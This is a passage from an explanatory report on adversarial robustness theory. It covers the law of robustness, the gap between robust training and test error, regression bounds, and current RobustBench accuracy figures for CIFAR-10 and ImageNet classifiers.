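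The law gives a necessary condition, so a large network can still be fragile. It also concerns a function's steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with a tiny average squared slope. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to m, rather than md, may be enough. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level.

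Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and squared training error σ² − a, an adversary who moves each training input by up to ε can raise that error to at most (√(σ² − a) + Lε)². On new data the error is at least σ² even without an attack. The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

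σ² − (√(σ² − a) + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.09, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. A smooth function that fits noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data. This gap comes from the unpredictable noise and would exist even without an adversary.

More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on L for arbitrary data, of order m^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, m^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts image networks. When they consider only functions with small error, the bound also depends on ε.

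Peng and Yang also prove a sharper result for regression, on how fast the worst-case error can shrink as m grows. When the input is a single number and the true function has bounded slope, the best possible error under attack is of the order of ε² + m^(−2/3). A predictor that fits every label exactly, or to within a fixed distance, has an extra error of the order of mε while mε is small. With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the best possible error is about 0.01 and the extra error is 0.1.

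The extra error arises because the adversary can move the input to a nearby training example with a noisy label. With m training examples in d dimensions, about mεᵈ are within reach of a perturbation of size ε. Once this number reaches 1, the error no longer vanishes as the sample grows, and beyond that point it increases with the sample size. The best rate is achievable again if the predictor is allowed to miss the labels by a margin of order √(log m).

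Peng and Yang conclude that networks with near-zero training error can't achieve optimal robustness. Their theorem assumes that inputs spread over the whole cube, but CIFAR-10 images with different labels are much further apart than the usual ε. An adversary therefore can't change one training image into another with a different label, so this mechanism doesn't directly explain why image networks are fragile. Overfitting is still a problem in adversarial training, where the robust loss can keep falling on training images while it rises on test images. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping training early helped.

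### Current robust accuracy

The highest accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity ε of 8/255, is 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. For ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, it is 62.12%, with 78.80% on unaltered images. Bunzel's comparison dates from July 2026, but the newest network on the leaderboard is from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

Both leading networks were modified after training with *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small deviations of hidden activations from their averages. Most of their robustness was present before this modification, which raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent from 76.36% to 78.21% and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images.

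The next table breaks down the robust risk of these and earlier networks. The last two columns are lower bounds. AutoAttack is a stronger test than 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Training | Images | ε | Attack | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | PGD, 20 steps | 5.4% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
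| TRADES, β = 6 | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | PGD, 20 steps | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |
| Best on RobustBench | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 6.4% | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Best on RobustBench | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 21.2% | 16.7% | 37.9% |

On CIFAR-10, about three quarters of the best network's remaining failures are images it classifies correctly until an attack alters them. The study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that people would score about 90% on such altered images, so at most 10 of the 24.7 percentage points may be due to changes that also mislead people. On ImageNet, more than half of the failures are ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs, and ε is only half as large.
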